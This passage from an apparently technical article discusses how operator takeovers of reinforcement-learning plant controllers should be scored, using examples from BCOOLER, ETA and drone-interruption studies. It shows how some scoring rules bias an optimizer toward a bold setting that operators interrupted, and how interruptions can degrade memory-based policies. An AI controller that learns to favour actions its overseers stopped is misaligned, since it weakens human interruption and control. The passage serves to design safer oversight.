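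The effect of interruptions also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each new result changes an estimate. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records from Drayton Valley to choose this rate, but its system only predicted sensor readings, so operators had nothing to take over. Suppose an optimizer that does act values the bold setting at 80, and each interrupted shift yields 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, six interrupted shifts in a row would bring the estimate below 48. With a rate of 0.01, it would take 61. Below 48, the optimizer will rarely try the bold setting again unless it deliberately explores, so one nervous crew could have a lasting effect.

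Suppliers' descriptions can make a system sound more adaptive than it is. Imubit's *reinforcement learning in industry* advertises a learning loop that "keeps refining in real-time", although the company's staff do the retraining. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes regularly updating a neural-network model of the plant, which would at least let new plant data affect the controller.

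### Scoring a takeover and handing back control

In BCOOLER's live tests, the building's own rules were in control by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by too much. Its developers and Trane, the building-management provider, could also disable it if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again by hand. Excluding the two hours after each daily changeover kept one controller's effects out of the other's results but removed about 8% of the data.

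That exclusion made the comparison fairer, but leaving out interrupted periods during training can create a bias of its own, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. In the example, the choice of scoring rule decides which setting wins:

| Scoring rule | Interrupted bold shift | Bold average | Cautious average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count savings up to the takeover | 10 | 45 | 48 |
| Also subtract 20 for each takeover | −10 | 35 | 48 |
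| Count savings and add 2 for each hour on | 12 | 54 | 64 |
| Leave out interrupted shifts | Not counted | 80 | 48 |
| Average the savings per hour on | 10 an hour | 10 an hour | 6 an hour |

The last two rules favour the bold setting even if operators stopped it just before it would have damaged a pump. A plant could avoid this by adding the estimated damage to the score when an investigation confirms the damage would have happened, and by not penalizing takeovers that turn out to be false alarms.

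The ETA researchers scored the automatic fallback differently in training and in live operation. The training reward included a term for ending a run early. In the live test, they kept scoring through any fallback, because RL would resume afterwards, and used the temperature shortfall to measure the harm. A measured temperature limit triggers the fallback in this system, so penalizing it is easier to justify than penalizing an operator's takeover. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn on real hardware, instead keeps the main policy's learning objective the same when a recovery policy replaces actions that look too risky or too uncertain.

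An interruption can worsen the performance of even a fixed policy if the policy has a memory, as the compressor policy does. Conrad, Panda and colleagues interrupted simulated drones whose networks carried information forward from earlier measurements (*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, 2026). The memory kept updating while someone else steered, and the drones were more likely to collide after their networks regained control. Among flights that would otherwise have succeeded, about 48% failed after one override of 20 steps, compared with 30% after four overrides of five steps each.

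In the drone test, clearing the network's memory at the handover made collisions more likely, because it also erased useful information. Networks that received a signal about the override did much better, and the best design cut collisions after the handover by 74%. Conditions change much faster for drones in traffic than in distillation columns, so the figures won't carry over to plants. But engineers can run the same test on a plant simulator before start-up, by interrupting the policy for an hour or a weekend and checking its first moves after it resumes.
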